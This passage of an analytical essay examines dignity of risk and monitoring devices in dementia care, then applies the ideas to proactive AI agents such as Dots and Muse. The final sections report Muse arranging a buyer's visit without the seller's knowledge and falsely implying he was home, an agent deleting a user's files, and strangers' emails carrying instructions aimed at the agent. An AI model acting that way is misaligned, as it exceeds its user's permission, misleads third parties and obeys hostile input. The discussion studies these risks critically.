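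His evidence on safety is weak, because he gives no injury figures and a visitor to a workshop is unlikely to meet workers who left after an accident. He suggests that the workers were careful because their foremen expected them to be, but good training or luck could also explain what he saw. The pretence at the amusement park is also a problem for his argument. The leaders deceived the members for the members' own good, which is paternalistic by Gerald Dworkin's definition, so exposing people to risk can bypass their choices just as protecting them can.

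### From intellectual disability to dementia

In *Dignity of risk in residential aged care*, Foundas (2025) credits Perske as the first to connect dignity with risk-taking, and describes how the idea spread to aged care, mental illness, hospice care and rehabilitation. Mental health services in Britain separately developed "positive risk-taking", which weighs the benefits of a risk against the harm of avoiding it. JRF (2014), a British research charity, argued for applying this to everyday life with dementia. Manthorpe and Moriarty had recommended a similar approach in 2010. Australia's Aged Care Act 2024 includes a statement of rights that supports residents' own decisions, including risky ones.

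Not all of Perske's argument transfers to dementia. The young people in Stockholm were learning to use buses and could expect to get better at it. *Managing risk for aging patients* (Ibrahim, Holmes and colleagues, 2019) quotes a definition of dignity of risk for care homes that still includes personal growth. Someone with dementia can sometimes relearn a task, but she will probably need more help next year than she does now. The case for letting her cook therefore has to depend mostly on what cooking means to her today. She has probably also cooked for decades, so stopping her would take away something she already had.

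Dementia also makes dignity of risk harder to apply. Ibrahim and Davis (2013), in *Impediments to applying the ‘dignity of risk’ principle*, list residents' fluctuating ability to make decisions and the number of people involved in each decision among the main obstacles. A resident may agree to a risk while she understands it, but no longer understand it when she takes it.

Restriction may also harm health, which should concern even people who care only about safety. Wilson and colleagues cite research finding that people with dementia who did more activities that mattered to them had less depression and better physical health after three months. This evidence is indirect, because nobody had restricted the less active people and healthier people find it easier to stay active. Foundas argues that protection can cause harm, for example when alarm mats discourage people from moving around, but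 gives no figures on health. *Understanding Risks in the Care of People With Dementia*, a review of hospital research, reports that studies concentrate on physical risks such as falls and malnutrition. The harms of restriction are therefore harder to assess, especially since records usually include falls but not long periods of boredom.

### Cooking alone in a shared building

Suppose a man with mild dementia lives alone in a block of flats and insists on cooking his own dinner. He has burnt two pans this year, and his daughter wants to disconnect the cooker. He remembers burning the pans, knows that forgetting one could start a fire, and says he would rather take that chance than eat delivered meals.

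Disconnecting the cooker for his own safety would be hard paternalism, because his decision to cook is informed. But when he leaves a pan on the heat, it is because he has forgotten it. A guard that cuts the power to a forgotten pan prevents something he never chose, so it is soft paternalism at most, and not paternalism at all if he agrees to it. This is a good reason to prefer the guard, even if disconnecting the cooker would prevent slightly more fires.

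He can accept a risk for himself but not on his neighbours' behalf. Protecting them isn't paternalism, so they can reasonably insist on a guard even if he objects. They can't reasonably demand that he pose no risk, because every cook in the building poses some, but Perske's standard of normal risk can also set a limit on risk to others. Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary resident has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of starting a fire that spreads, and his chance is 1 in 400. A guard that prevents 80% of these fires brings his risk down to 1 in 2,000, and his neighbours then have no more reason to ban his cooking than each other's. If it prevents only half, his risk is still two and a half times the ordinary one, and the building may need sprinklers or someone to check on him at dinner time.

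A family can also cite the neighbours' safety when its real worry is the man himself. One check is to ask how the building's managers would respond if a resident without dementia had burnt two pans. If they would give a warning and fit a new smoke alarm, the neighbours' safety doesn't justify taking away the man's cooker.

### Neglect and liability

Respect for risk can become an excuse for neglect. A care home without enough staff to walk with a resident might say it is honouring her choice to walk alone, but that choice means little if nobody offered to walk with her. Foundas thinks the duty of care includes both preventing harm and helping people take risks, and recognises that this may require more staff or changes to the building. So the support carers give after a person chooses a risk also matters. In the block of flats, they could fit the guard, check that the man can restart it,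 and visit more often if he burns another pan.

Foundas describes a composite case in which the risk is harder to reduce. George, a care home resident in his 80s, has trouble swallowing but refuses to have his tablets crushed. His doctor finds that he has the capacity to decide, and he signs an agreement accepting the risk. Carers still have to watch him nearly choke, which distresses them. The agreement is evidence of what George wants, but it doesn't make swallowing safer. The home could still ask his doctor whether he needs every tablet, and consider the strain on staff when it decides who helps him.

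Carers also worry about being held responsible for an injury. For *Developing Dignity of Risk Education*, Murray, Gillis and colleagues (2025) collected more than 600 surveys from healthcare staff in Nova Scotia. Most staff knew little or nothing about dignity of risk, though most thought it moderately to very important. They named fear of liability as one obstacle, along with paternalistic attitudes, ageism and an excessive focus on safety. *Dignity of Risk Attuned Care* (Murray and Durette, 2025) attributes part of the problem to misconceptions about liability. But some of the worry is realistic, because care providers have legal duties to residents, staff and regulators.

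Manthorpe and Moriarty recommend a written plan that sets out the benefits and risks of an activity, how likely and serious each is, and what staff will do if something goes wrong. The plan gives a carer evidence that the decision was reasonable, though it can't guarantee that nobody will sue. It also makes the benefits visible to managers, who would otherwise see only the accident reports.

### What people with dementia and their families called patronising

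Löbe and Petersen (2025), in *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, interviewed 12 people with dementia and 15 family caregivers in Germany. They used short comic strips to explain three kinds of device and asked what each would mean for independence, safety, privacy and social life.

| Device | What participants thought could be patronising | Where the two groups differed |
|---|---|---|
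| GPS bracelet that reports the wearer's location, either constantly or on leaving a set area | Being unable to shop or visit someone without others knowing | Some caregivers would reduce the wearer's privacy for safety. Some people with dementia would accept less safety to keep their privacy or independence |
| Camera that detects early signs of negative emotions and alerts a caregiver | Controlling or suppressing the person's feelings | Caregivers raised concerns about data security and about monitoring of their own work |
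| Hangers that guide the order of dressing, or a screen that suggests suitable clothes | Choosing clothes for people without letting them change the choice | People with dementia stressed fear of the technology and a preference for human help. Caregivers doubted that it suited users' abilities |

Both groups also saw benefits. They liked the bracelet best, because it could let people go out alone and needed no technical skill. They were most critical of the camera. One caregiver, Ms. Schneider, thought that calming someone at the first sign of anger would be like keeping them on drugs. Many participants believed that people with dementia have a right to express anger as long as they don't endanger anyone.

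Participants found more things patronising than Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism covers. A device that only passes on information can restrict people through what others do with that information. A bracelet doesn't stop its wearer from going anywhere, but Mr. Schwarz, who has dementia, expected that someone who kept going to a lake against instructions would be told off afterwards. Some participants accepted advice from the dressing aids on the order to put clothes on in, but not a fixed choice of outfit. Ms. Schneider thought a man who had always picked out his own clothes might accept a suggestion more readily from a hanger than from a carer, so a machine can sometimes feel less patronising than a person.

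Some of the people with dementia preferred relying on others to having more independence, because they feared accidents or getting lost. Similarly, the seven nursing home residents with dementia interviewed for *I'm Not a Risk-Taker* (Behrens, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) described themselves as risk avoiders. Both findings are reasons to ask before assuming that someone wants to go out or cook alone. They are consistent with the dignity of risk, which is a claim about what people may do if they wish.

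Löbe and Petersen's participants were mostly imagining devices they had never used, and nearly all of those with dementia were in the early stages. Some may not have had dementia, because an MMSE score below 28 was enough to qualify, and scores of 26 and 27 usually mean no impairment. Many rejected the devices for themselves for now but could imagine using them if their condition got worse. Their refusals are good evidence of what they wanted when interviewed, but a family would need to ask again before relying on those refusals a few years later.

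## Door alarms and location tags for people who wander

A man with dementia opens his front door at 3 a.m. A sensor on the door frame can detect that the door is open, but not why he opened it, and each possible reason calls for a different response. He may be looking for the toilet, or be in too much pain to lie still. He was a baker for 40 years and may think he is late for his shift. He may just want some air.

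| Why he opened the door | What would help | What could make things worse |
|---|---|---|
| He is looking for the toilet | A light showing him the way | Sending him back to bed |
| He is in pain, or his medicine makes him restless | Pain relief or a different medicine | A sedative that hides the cause |
| He thinks he is due at the bakery | A cup of tea and a chat about the bakery | Arguing with him or blocking the door |
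| He is lost in his own house and wants to go home | Company and familiar objects | A voice from a speaker he can't see |
| He wants some air | A coat, and a garden or someone to walk with | A locked door |

The Mental Welfare Commission's *Safe to wander?*, which advises Scottish hospitals and care homes, also lists constipation, infection, hunger, boredom and fear among the possible reasons for wandering. It recommends looking for a treatable cause before considering any device. When people believe they have somewhere to go, the most likely reason is a task from their past, such as going to work or making the family's dinner. A daughter who knows her father was a baker can guess that he is heading out at 3 a.m. to go to work, though the guess would be much weaker if he had been a teacher. A door sensor can't make this guess unless someone has entered his old job, and even then it will be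 wrong on a night when he is up because of a bladder infection.

### A disputed word

Researchers usually define wandering by the route a person takes. *The Ethics of Electronic Tracking Devices in Dementia Care* (Howes, Denier and colleagues, 2024) lists lapping (walking in circuits), pacing and random movement as its typical patterns. Others define it by how the walking looks to an observer, as in the phrase "seemingly aimless or disoriented ambulation", quoted in *Ethical Considerations in Electronic Monitoring of the Cognitively Impaired* (Yang and Kels, 2017).

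Critics object that walking can seem aimless only because the observer doesn't know its purpose. The Mental Welfare Commission thinks the behaviour usually means something to the person. After a long debate, it kept the word "wandering" only because care staff use it most. Hughes (2008), in *Safer walking?*, gives "persistent walking" as an alternative, but that term doesn't describe a man who opens the door once.

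How wandering is defined affects what a device detects. Software that looks for circuits and pacing would send an alert about a woman who walks laps of the garden for exercise. It would miss a man walking straight towards a bus stop he last used 30 years ago, although he is in much more danger.

### What the devices do

The table starts with the measures that restrict the man's movement least. It includes the older methods that devices might replace.

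| Measure | What happens | What he can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken message | A recording says that it is night and everyone is asleep | Ignore it and go out |
| Bed or door sensor | An alert wakes his wife | Go out, unless she stops him |
| Boundary tag | Care home staff get an alert when he passes a certain door | Go out, unless they stop him |
| GPS tag with a virtual fence | His wife gets a message when he leaves a set area, and can look up where he is | Go out until someone fetches him |
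| Constant watching | Someone keeps him in sight | Go where that person lets him |
| Automatic lock | The front door locks at night, or when his tag comes near it | Move around indoors |
| Locked building | Nobody can leave without a key or code | Move around indoors, like every other resident |
| Sedation | Medicine makes him drowsy | Often very little, and he may fall on the way to the toilet |

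A ranking by privacy would be different, because a locked door reveals nothing about him, while a GPS tag can show his wife every shop he visits.

Sensors that respond later send fewer false alerts but leave less time to act. Suppose the man gets out of bed twice a night, opens the front door three times a month and walks away from the house once a month. A bed sensor would wake his wife about 60 times a month, a door sensor three times and a virtual fence once. But the bed sensor would wake her while he was still in the bedroom, whereas the fence would wake her only after he had left the house.

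Suppose the fence is 200 metres from the house, and the tag reports its position every five minutes. Walking at four kilometres an hour, he could be more than 300 metres past the fence before the message arrives. If his wife then needs ten minutes to dress and start the car, he could be 1.2 kilometres from home. A smaller fence would give her an earlier warning, but she would also get a message whenever he went to the corner shop.

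An automatic lock doesn't depend on his wife waking up. But a lock that responds only to the time or to an approaching tag works the same way whatever the person's reason for opening the door. The lock must also open in a fire.

A system could instead try several weaker measures in turn, as in least-to-most prompting. It could light the way to the toilet when he gets up, play a message if he opens the front door, and wake his wife if he hasn't come back within a minute. He could walk about 70 metres in that minute, which may be acceptable on a quiet street but not beside a main road. A voice in the dark could also frighten him, so the family would need to try the message with him first.

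### How often people get lost

Estimates of how many people with dementia wander range from 15% to 60%, according to *Ethical perspectives on GPS tracking for people with dementia*. The range is probably wide because studies define wandering differently. Getting lost is less common. The Mental Welfare Commission cites a 1998 survey in which up to 40% of people with dementia got lost at some point, and 5% did so repeatedly over many months. More than 70% of those who got lost repeatedly moved into institutional care.

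Together, these figures suggest that of 1,000 people with dementia, between 150 and 600 wander but only about 50 repeatedly get lost. Tagging everyone who wanders would therefore put tags on three to 12 times as many people as tagging only those who repeatedly get lost.

Getting lost can be fatal. Yang and Kels report that more than half of people who wander and are still missing after 24 hours die or suffer serious injuries. The figure leaves out people found on the first day, so it doesn't measure the risk for everyone who wanders. Injuries may also explain why some people stay missing, since a man who has fallen into a ditch is harder to find than one sitting at a bus stop. But cold and dehydration get worse with time, so finding people sooner should save some lives.

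Police in the United States spend an average of nine hours finding a missing person with dementia, at $1,500 an hour, or about $13,500 per search, according to Yang and Kels. A sheriff's office in California supports Project Lifesaver, a tracking wristband scheme that helps find people "often within minutes", as reported in Paso Robles Daily News' *Sheriff's Office urges families to consider Project Lifesaver wristbands* (2026). The wristbands may well save hours, but the two search times aren't a fair comparison, because families who sign up for a wristband may also notice sooner that someone has gone.

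People who wander can lose their home even if they come back unharmed. *Electronic Tracking Devices for People With Dementia* notes that a single incident can lead to a move into institutional care, although the person wants to stay at home. A device that prevents one such incident might postpone the move, and this is one of the strongest arguments for using it.

### Evidence that alarms and tags work

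The evidence that these devices prevent harm is weak. The early studies of boundary alarms were small and compared events or attitudes before and after a home installed the alarms, so other changes in care could explain the results. Milne, van der Pol and colleagues (2014), in *The use of global positional satellite location in dementia*, found little high-quality evidence about whether GPS is acceptable, effective or worth its cost. In July 2026, Howes, Denier and colleagues, in *Guiding the Ethics of Locator Devices in Dementia Care*, still described the evidence for locator devices as mixed.

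Milne and colleagues ran an observational study in Scotland to prepare for a randomised trial. To get a GPS device from the local service, a person needed road safety skills and a caregiver who could charge the battery every day, make sure the person carried the device, and go out to search. These conditions are sensible, but they exclude people who live alone without such help, who may be in the most danger. Good results among people who met the conditions wouldn't show that GPS works for those excluded.

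Most other research consists of interviews. *Supporting safe walking and managing missing incidents in dementia* reviewed 25 qualitative studies, 19 of which discussed technology. Caregivers generally found the devices helpful, felt less anxious, and thought the person with dementia had become more independent. *Electronic tracking for people with dementia who get lost outside the home* (2010) draws on interviews with ten family carers, who reported similar benefits, though the device was often unreliable. The researchers found these carers through a company that supplied the trackers, so families who had tried GPS and given up were probably missing.

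Reassurance benefits a carer who hasn't slept properly for months, but it isn't evidence that the person who wanders is safe. The Mental Welfare Commission warns that the person may be unaware of dangers inside the permitted area, or may come to harm outside it before anyone can respond to the alert.

Good trials are lacking partly because serious harm is uncommon, so a trial that measured it would have to be very large. Suppose that each year 1% of people who qualify for a tag die or suffer a serious injury after getting lost, and that tags halve this. A trial would need about 9,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could still measure how long people stay missing, how often they go out and how soon they move into care.

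Such a trial should also count the harm from false alerts. Staff who hear too many alarms may stop responding, as some did in the UK care homes described earlier. Howes and colleagues add that answering an alert can harm other residents, because a care worker may have to leave while washing or feeding one of them. A rule that staff must reach every alarm within a set time can make this worse. At home, a wife who is woken by the bed sensor 60 times a month may turn it off and get no alert on the night her husband leaves.

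### Greater freedom or more surveillance

Supporters of tagging think it can give people more freedom than the alternatives. *Tracking patients who wander* (McShane, Hope and Wilkinson, 1994) argued that electronic transmitters could increase both the liberty and the safety of people with dementia in the right circumstances. If the baker's family would otherwise lock him in, a tag could let him walk to the park. Supporters also answer the charge of stigma by pointing out that being lost and half-dressed beside a main road at night is humiliating.

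*Social Innovation Toward a Meaningful Everyday Life for Nursing Home Residents* describes care homes with few fences, where residents who found walking calming could go out with a GPS tag and without staff following them. The homes discussed tracking with the residents, their relatives and doctors before introducing it. The researchers' account shows that a tag can replace a fence, though they observed daily life in the homes and didn't run a trial.

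The public seems broadly sympathetic to tagging. *Ethical issues and Tagging in Dementia* reports a survey in which most people thought tagging could be a reasonable response to the case they read, and considerably better than locking doors. They were less certain about civil liberties, stigma and dignity, and some wanted professionals to be involved. In ARK's 2014 survey in Northern Ireland, 53% of people thought that someone with early dementia should definitely or probably have a device for locating them, and 59% thought so for someone who had had dementia for a long time. In both cases, 19% were opposed. These surveys of other people's opinions don't show how it feels to wear a tag.

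Many people with dementia dislike the word "tagging" because of its link with crime. One wrote in the online discussion *Asstive Technology or Tagging* that people with the disease had done nothing wrong. Calling the device a locator could be less insulting, but it wouldn't change who can see the wearer's location.

Eltis (2005), in *Society's Most Vulnerable Under Surveillance*, objects more broadly that the law mainly protects people's privacy against the state and strangers, but the people who tag someone with dementia are usually relatives who love them, so hardly anyone questions the tagging. Eltis also fears that tagging could become compulsory in practice. Once it is normal, a family that doesn't use a tag might look negligent, and an insurer might refuse to cover someone who had rejected one while still able to decide.

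A tag may also reassure a daughter or let a care home manage with fewer staff without helping the wearer, who may see fewer people and go out no more than before. The Mental Welfare Commission insists that nobody should use the technology merely to save money on staff. The University of Oxford's *Controversy over electronic tagging* reports that Desmond O'Neill, in a 2013 debate in the *British Medical Journal*, called wandering "a form of communication" and wanted carers to find out what drives it. A tag can show that the baker has reached the high street, but his carers still need to find out why he went there.

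Much of this disagreement depends on whether a tag replaces a lock or is added to it. In the interviews with ten carers, most preferred to use tracking as a back-up to supervision and locked doors, but they used it to preserve the person's independence where they thought the person was unlikely to come to harm. Howes and colleagues warn that a tag doesn't guarantee that caregivers will allow more freedom. A family can check this by counting how often the man goes out in the month before he gets the tag and the month after. If the number doesn't rise, the tag may still be useful in an emergency, but the family can't justify it on the grounds that it gives him more freedom.

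ECRI's *The Pros and Cons of Electronically Monitoring the Wandering Dementia Patient* (2013) reports that Rupert McShane, who argued for GPS in the 2013 debate, recommended it for people who repeatedly get lost, about 5% of those with dementia. Limiting GPS to this group answers some of Eltis's concerns, but people must get lost several times to qualify and could die the first time.

### Consent and refusal

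People who can understand what a tag does have the right to refuse it, and the dignity of risk can include accepting the chance of getting lost. Developers interviewed in the studies of missing incidents said some people with early dementia want to start using a device while they can still get used to it.

White and Montgomery (2014), in *Electronic tracking for people with dementia*, interviewed ten carers about how they had decided to use GPS and how far the person with dementia had taken part. They separately examined secret use, which came up in the interviews. A tag sewn into a coat causes no distress as long as the wearer doesn't find it. But he can't refuse a tag he doesn't know about, so his family loses the best evidence of whether he minds. If he finds it, he may stop trusting them. The tag also won't help if he leaves at night without his coat.

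Yang and Kels think deception is usually wrong, but accept that safety, proper care and the limits of what caregivers can manage may sometimes outweigh a refusal by someone who lacks capacity. Liougas and Grigorovich, who described the care home resident who kept sliding off his wristband, give such refusals more weight. They want homes to check consent continually, and to pause when the benefits are hypothetical but the distress is immediate. The home in their example also hoped to use residents' location data to develop software that predicts falls, which might help future residents but is a poor reason to make this man wear a wristband.

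Researchers at a Dutch nursing home respected this kind of refusal. According to *Personalising Management of Behavioural and Psychological Symptoms of Dementia in Nursing Homes*, residents' legal representatives had agreed to location tags shaped like thick identity cards. Three residents dropped out because they disliked the tags, and the researchers excluded their data. Letting them stop was easier because the tags were for research. When a home relies on a tag to keep someone off a main road, that person could be in danger without it.

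The 2026 framework by Howes and colleagues includes questions for these harder cases. If the baker keeps taking off his wristband, the first question is whether he objects to being tracked, to wearing something, or to everything that morning. Others are how often he refuses, why he needs a device at all and what else his carers could offer. If the strap itches, his daughter could suggest a tag on his keyring. If he shakes his head whenever she explains that the device shows her where he is, moving it to his keys without telling him would only hide the disagreement. She could arrange an evening walk with a neighbour instead.

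These questions belong to a larger set with three themes. "Vision" covers what the device is for and who should benefit, "process" covers how people make and review the decision, and "impact" covers the effects on individuals, organisations and society. Separate questions help developers think about the same issues during design. Howes and colleagues drew on 64 papers and feedback from 17 people, including ethicists, care professionals, developers, older adults and relatives. They didn't directly consult anyone with dementia, partly because most of the feedback was in writing. They intend the questions for structured discussions and don't claim that these will produce a single right answer. Nobody has yet shown that families or care homes make better decisions with the framework, but those who use it have to say who benefits before they buy a device.

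### When a device becomes a restraint

Under the Mental Welfare Commission's definition, staff restrain a person if their actions, planned or not, stop the person from doing what he or she wants and so limit that person's freedom. A tag therefore isn't a restraint while its wearer can walk where he likes, but it becomes part of one when staff respond to its alert by turning him back. Under Scottish law, any measure for an adult without capacity must bring a benefit that nothing else could achieve and restrict the person as little as possible.

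Stricter rules apply when restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty. In England and Wales, a care home or hospital then needs authorisation from the local authority, according to the British Geriatrics Society's *Commentary on the 2026 Supreme Court decision to redefine deprivation of liberty*. Under the 2014 *Cheshire West* ruling, people were deprived of their liberty if they lacked capacity, were under continuous supervision and control, and were not free to leave.

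The Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026 replaced that test with an overall assessment. The factors in the government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*, include locked doors, sedation, how long the restrictions last, how they affect the person and whether the person objects. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) report in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* that the court called it a "fairly limited" restriction to lock a care home's doors to keep people who can't look after themselves from wandering into the street.

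Fewer residents behind locked doors will therefore probably count as deprived of their liberty, so fewer will get the legal safeguards that apply to people who are. The court responded that people in care have other protections, including independent reviews. Homes must also still consider less restrictive options under the Mental Capacity Act, so they should ask whether a garden or a location tag could replace the lock.

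A resident's objections now matter more. Kelly and colleagues explain that someone who is in conditions that look like detention and shows that he doesn't accept them usually counts as deprived of his liberty. Sedation is relevant if it could suppress his objections, because silence is poor evidence that a drowsy person is content. According to the Supreme Court's press summary, nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt about how a person feels.

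A door sensor could provide some of the evidence about whether a resident is happy to stay. If its log shows that he tried the locked front door 40 times last month, staff would find it hard to claim that he is. But he may have been looking for the toilet, so they would still need to find out where he was trying to go.

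## What carries over to AI assistants

An assistant that can read its user's email usually has better evidence of what they want than a sensor on a door frame would provide. People write about their plans, and a language model can connect a message to a receipt or a calendar date. The assistant can also do more than sound an alarm when it acts on a guess, such as spend the user's money or write to other people.

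### What Dots and Muse do without asking

OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026. Each has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that they will "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

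Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, reports that a Dot looks for such opportunities by reading the user's connected apps with tools that can't change anything. One early tester's Dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a client, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. Meta launched a rival agent, Muse, in the same month. The publicity image in The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* includes an offer to order Halloween costumes.

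| Action | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Read email and other apps | Allowed once the user connects the app | Depends on the access the user sets for each app |
| Send a message | Depends on what the user lets the Dot do alone | Needs approval for email, but users can permit some replies in advance |
| Buy something | Needs approval every time | Needs approval every time |
| Sign in to an account | Can use a password manager | Can use stored passwords without seeing them |

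Both companies are strictest about purchases. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check for every payment an agent makes. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) explains that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Meta requires a separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card.

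The rules for messages depend more on settings and on the software's judgement. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users write themselves and a separate check before a Dot acts. Gear Live (2026) reports that Muse also has a second program, Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* adds that Sentinel prompts the user for permission when it judges that necessary. Whether the user is asked can therefore depend on another inference by the software.

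In late September, Matt Robb was selling a keyboard in Toronto and had given Muse standing permission to answer messages on Facebook Marketplace. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Muse arranged for a buyer to collect the keyboard from Robb's building without telling Robb. Muse's reply suggested that he was home, but he was out, and the buyer left after about 20 minutes. Robb had expected Muse to ask again before agreeing to a visit.

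### Whether a model knows when to ask

Horvitz's threshold depends on both the benefit of a right action and the harm of a wrong one, whereas OpenAI's permission settings focus on the harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* release notes list three options for workplace administrators: ask every time, ask before any change, or ask only before important actions, which is the default. Under the default, ChatGPT reads from connected apps freely but asks before doing anything that could have a real effect elsewhere, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists examples such as sending an email, deleting a file and changing security settings. The criteria don't include how sure the model is that the user wants the action.

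Leaving the model's confidence out of the decision is sensible as long as nobody knows how far to trust it. Suppose a wrong purchase does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, so the assistant has to be 99% sure. About 300 correct guesses in a row would be good evidence that fewer than 1% are wrong, because a run that long has only a 5% chance of happening if the error rate is 1%. Few people book 300 flights in a lifetime, so the evidence would have to come from other people's purchases, which may be a poor guide to this user's. Calibration is therefore hardest to check for rare, harmful actions, where it matters most. It is easier to check for frequent actions that do little harm, such as drafting replies, because someone who gets 20 drafts a week soon provides enough data.

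Models can also ask too many questions. In the household planning test by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the assistant trained specifically to ask questions did worse than one that asked far fewer. This suggests that training a model to ask questions may not teach it which ones matter.

### When to interrupt

COACH had to prompt a woman while she was still at the sink. An assistant working in the background can do the work at one time and interrupt the user at another, for example by comparing fares overnight and mentioning the result at breakfast. This makes it easier to interrupt at natural breaks in a task, which research on interruptions favours. Doing so is harder if the assistant can reach the user anywhere. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced in October 2026 that Dots would start sending some US subscribers unprompted text messages with updates that might be relevant.

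In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), a reporter who had rarely found an agent useful, describes being amazed by what a Dot pointed out after an almost effortless setup. These first impressions can't show how many notices people ignore after six months, or how many useful ones the Dot failed to send.

Half of COACH's prompts were unwarranted, and the share would be higher for an email assistant with the same false-alarm rate of 26%, because few messages call for help. Suppose someone gets 200 messages a day and four of them call for help. The assistant would send about 51 needless notices. Even at a rate of 2%, it would send about four, roughly as many as the useful ones. An assistant that monitors every message therefore has to correctly ignore nearly all the ones that need nothing.

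### Whether users read what they approve

Muse asked Robb too little. Agents that ask too often have the same problem as the beeping stove guard, whose users may press the button without checking the hob. Techlicious cites Anthropic's figure that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic links this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

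The 93% approval rate is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks. If 95 of 100 requests are fine and five are harmful, a user who reads every request carefully approves 95%, and a user who reads none approves 100%. The two users differ only on the five harmful requests. A better test would give people a realistic task with nothing real at stake, include some requests they should refuse, and count how many of those they approve.

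The face or fingerprint scan in ChatGPT Wallet proves who approved a purchase, but not that they read the total. Many people make the same gesture dozens of times a day to unlock a phone. The wording of the request may matter more than the scan. Robb might have approved "Reply to the buyer?" without thinking, but "Tell the buyer to come to your building this evening?" would have reminded him that he was going out.

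A second program like Sentinel could reduce the number of requests by blocking dangerous actions itself. It is less likely to help with a guess about what the user wants, unless it has better evidence than the first program did.

### Skill and initiative

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now has a trial feature that predicts the user's next message. It is on by default for those who have access. The user presses a key to accept the suggestion and then has to send it, so they still decide whether to use an idea that came from the software. Someone who gets used to this could start to wait for suggestions, much as a person with prompt dependence waits for a prompt.

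Handing a task to an agent isn't harmful in itself. A freelancer who forgets invoices is better off with a Dot that remembers them. But approving an agent's work takes some of the skill that the agent replaces. A traveller who hasn't compared fares for two years may not notice that a proposed flight is overpriced or lands 60 miles from the city. If relying on the agent weakens this judgement, the user is less likely to catch its mistakes when asked to confirm its work.

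Avorn and Langer's experiment, in which nursing home residents did worse at a jigsaw after getting help with one, is a reason to look for a similar effect in people who use agents. However, nursing home residents doing jigsaws differ greatly from working adults handling invoices, and users who feel their abilities slipping can turn the help down. Researchers could use the same design to test an agent. They could randomly assign people to receive finished work, only hints, or no agent for several months, then have everyone work without an agent for two weeks. They should record which tasks people remember to start as well as how well they do them, because an agent that identifies tasks before the user does may affect initiative before it affects skill.

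### A flight mentioned in an email

Suppose a woman writes to her sister that she might fly to Lisbon for the sister's birthday, from 12 to 15 March, if she can get the time off. Her AI assistant finds a non-refundable direct return flight on those dates for £140. It estimates a 70% chance that she still wants to go and, if she does, a 50% chance that she would choose this flight. The chance that she wants this flight is therefore 35%.

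**Holding back** is right if the email is poor evidence of a plan. She may have written it only to be polite to her sister, or her manager may not have answered yet. The assistant can keep checking the fare and watch for the manager's reply, from which it would learn more than from asking her. Waiting is a mistake if the fare is rising and she has forgotten to check it.

**Hinting** means telling her that direct flights on her dates start at £140. Whether to hint depends only on the 70% guess, because the hint is useful even if she prefers another flight. If a useful hint does four times as much good as a useless one does harm, hinting is worthwhile when the guess is more than 20% likely to be right. The assistant should still consider where the hint will appear, since a notice about Lisbon on a shared screen could spoil a surprise. Some people also won't like learning that the assistant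 read a letter to their sister.

An assistant can **draft** an itinerary on little more than the user's hint, as long as nothing leaves the assistant's own computer. Entering her passport number on an airline's website or paying to hold a seat goes beyond drafting. A draft can also steer her towards the flight it includes, so the assistant should show her one or two others.

**Asking** whether to book makes sense once her leave is approved, because a yes would then be enough to go ahead. The question should state the total price with luggage, the airport, that the ticket is non-refundable, and which email the guess is based on. Offering a choice between booking this flight and seeing others is safer than asking a yes/no question. If she doesn't answer, the assistant shouldn't book.

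Buying without asking saves her a minute, worth perhaps £1, and avoids the risk that the fare rises before she replies. Avoiding a 10% chance of a £40 rise is worth another £4. If she doesn't want the flight, buying it costs her £140, while asking wastes about £1 of her time. Buying is therefore better than asking only if the probability that she wants the flight is above 139/(139 + 5), or about 97%. With a 50% chance of a £100 rise, the threshold falls to 73%, still about twice the assistant's estimate.

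Free cancellation for a day would help, but only if she noticed the booking in time. Suppose cancelling takes £5 worth of trouble and she has a 10% chance of missing the deadline. An unwanted booking then costs £19 on average, and the threshold is 78% if the chance of a fare rise is still 10%.

Even a high probability wouldn't give the assistant permission. She could give permission by telling the assistant to book a direct flight on those dates for under £150 once her manager agrees. Dots and Muse would still stop for her approval before paying. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the purchase over time, and an instruction with limits like these is a much better basis for that than a remark to a sister.

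### Where the comparison fails

COACH's designers assumed the user had one goal, handwashing, which has five known steps. They could score 750 outcomes because they knew what a correct handwash looked like. Nobody can list the steps of everything a person might want an AI assistant to do with an email account, so the assistant's error rate on tasks involving invoices is weak evidence of its error rate on tasks involving flights.

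COACH's mistakes also affected few people beyond the user and the caregiver, whereas Robb's buyer had agreed to nothing and lost an evening trip. An agent can harm its user even when it guesses correctly, because some businesses refuse to deal with agents. The restaurant booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use them, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Axios also mentions that Meta employee Summer Yue reported that another agent, OpenClaw, had deleted files from her computer. Ortiz describes a new screen where users can watch, stop or redirect a Dot's work, but a stop button only helps if the user notices the problem before the files are deleted.

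Nobody tried to trick COACH, but strangers can write to a user's inbox, and their messages can contain instructions meant for the agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, which gives guidance on an earlier agent, advises users to avoid vague requests such as "Check my email and handle everything."

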